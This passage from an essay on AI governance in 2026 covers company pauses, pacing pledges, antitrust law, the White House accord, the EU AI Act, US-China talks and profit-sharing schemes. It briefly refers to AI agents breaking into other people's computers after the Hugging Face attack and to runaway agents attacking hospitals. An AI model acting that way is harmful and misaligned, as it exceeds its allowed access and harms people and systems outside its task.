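In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and that new safety requirements slow down its releases. These changes have outlasted the pauses, so they are better evidence of restraint than two weeks without training. They may also be in OpenAI's own interest, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The Hugging Face attack may simply have raised OpenAI's estimate of its own losses from a disaster, $C$ in the earlier payoff table.

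We also see only the pauses that companies announce, so we can't tell how often developers have quietly stopped or continued after a bad test. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if a rival had been about to release something much better. A few months of cases can show that leading companies sometimes stop work for weeks when they are frightened or embarrassed, but not that they would stop for a year, or when stopping meant losing the race for good.

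### Promises to slow down together

If every company paused at once, none would fall behind the others. By August, employees of the leading developers had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios described the companies as having joined forces on it and noted that they all preferred the mild word "pacing". However, an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer, and a company can claim that almost any speed of development is "pacing".

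Dario Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

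Rivals matched only the part that burdens them least. Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down unless someone acts on what they find. They could still make later agreements possible by showing each company what its rivals are doing.

Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but he gave little support for this. He would have to explain what China would do with a lead and compare that with the danger of a race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to do. Chinese developers are also about half a year behind, so a pause of a few weeks wouldn't put them ahead.

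Competition law may also prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for six months, the agreement would closely resemble the vending machines' cartel. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. A professional association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

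Companies face less antitrust risk when they agree on how to test models than when they agree on when to release them. They can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A law that required every company to pause would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

### What governments have done

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an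 independent board committee responsible for all of this.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that the companies signed voluntarily. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. So each company can pick its own examiner, and a poor result brings no legal penalty. The accord covers the main American rivals, which Anthropic's policy can't do, but no Chinese developer signed it.

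The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates at least make it possible to see whether a company is late. A federal task force should also report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. None of this limits how capable a model may become or how quickly.

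The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $70 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to $2.1 billion.

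These rules apply to American and Chinese companies if they offer models in the EU. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 but still has to obey the law. However, a company could keep its best model out of Europe and use it for its own research at home. It is too early to say how the Commission will use its powers, because investigations and appeals usually take years. The EU has also postponed the duties it imposes on high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, partly because it worried about European competitiveness.

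Some American states have passed laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document for such legal requirements, so its more ambitious policy remains voluntary. Illinois has made audits compulsory, whereas companies agree to them voluntarily under the accord. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own safeguards, but a company with weak safeguards may pass. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

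In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. Governments moved somewhat faster in 2026 than this comparison suggests. The White House got its accord about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but only by leaving out anything that would have needed a vote in Congress.

The fear that restraint will hand the lead to a rival depends most on relations between the US and China. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. According to China's foreign ministry, the governments would also set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

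Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the talks were still to come and that neither side had said publicly who would staff the US-China channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel wouldn't require either country to slow down, but it could prevent a war if one country's runaway agents attacked the other's hospitals and the victim mistook the accident for a deliberate attack by the other government.

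Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, they agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether an officer or software ordered a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved, as the two leaders agreed, but wouldn't really be making the decision.

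In the same week, the US tightened its controls on chips and on renting them remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the military understanding, told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments seem willing to cooperate on accidents and keep competing on everything else.

### Who gains from rules

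Critics of regulation argue that it protects the companies already in front. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead raises the barrier for anyone else who wants to build a frontier model. But that cost grows with the amount of computing, so a company a tenth of the size would pay about a tenth as much. Fixed costs are a better example. If an audit and the lawyers to prepare for it cost $20 million, that is negligible for a company with revenue of $70 billion but ruinous for one with revenue of $30 million.

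The accord's six signatories will also work out standards that newcomers may later have to meet. They could choose standards that suit their own methods, as guilds did.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But these rules can also exempt important companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5 probably took fewer, although it scored higher than Grok 4. The Commission can add individual models like this to its list if it notices them.

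Another objection is that rules slow down only the countries that adopt them. If American companies had a six-month lead and paused once for two weeks while Chinese companies kept working, the Americans would keep most of their lead. But if they paused for two weeks every quarter, they would lose eight weeks a year, and the lead would be gone in a little over three years.

Followers learn a great deal from the leader's publications and products, so a slower leader would probably slow them down too, contrary to this calculation's assumption that their speed does not depend on the leader's. Once they drew level, they would also have to find out for themselves what works. And a country that avoids a serious accident keeps its data centres running and keeps public support. These points make limited restraint look like an acceptable risk. They are much weaker if AI starts to improve itself rapidly,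 because a few weeks could then permanently decide the ranking.

Trump holds a strong form of the opposing view, and told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the US rejects any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The same month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. No major government has come close to adopting her position.

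### Making first place worth less

Other rules change what the winner gets rather than how fast the race goes. Competition law can force a leader to share with its rivals. In 1956, the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by licensing its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. In 2025, a court ordered Google to give rivals some of its search data and banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its AI app. A similar order could require an AI company to sell access to its best model on equal terms, which would shorten the time its rivals need to copy it.

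The AT&T case took seven years and the Google case almost five, much longer than any lead in AI has lasted so far. Courts can prevent a monopoly from lasting for decades, but they would be too slow to stop a company that needed only months to make its lead permanent.

Companies could also promise in advance to share their gains. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that a company sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little now because no company has ever come close to earning that much. For the same reason, the contract restrains nobody yet, and a company that did become so rich might have the lawyers and political influence to escape it.

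Whether the clause would discourage racing depends on its design. If each developer in the earlier race for a prize worth 10 had to give the public half its winnings, all the payoffs would halve, and racing would still be the better choice as long as they would lose only the prize in a catastrophe. If they instead had to give away more than 69% of any winnings above 5, a lone racer would do worse than a developer that paced itself. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so the clause would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

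Owning part of a rival works better. If each developer received 35% of the other's winnings, pacing would be the better choice whatever the other did. Competition authorities dislike such arrangements because companies that own part of each other have less reason to compete.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) applies a similar idea to countries. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. A foreign government that stood to profit from the leading company's success would have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the company's data centres. The plan requires no new world body, and investors already own much of the industry.

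Owning shares would do little for people who have no savings to invest, unless their governments bought shares for them. It also wouldn't make foreign shareholders secure. If the home country used AGI to dominate other countries, these shareholders might become richer but still have no say in what happened to them. They would also depend on the home country to keep paying them. In June, the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in an evening, and it might be able to cut off foreign shareholders almost as quickly.
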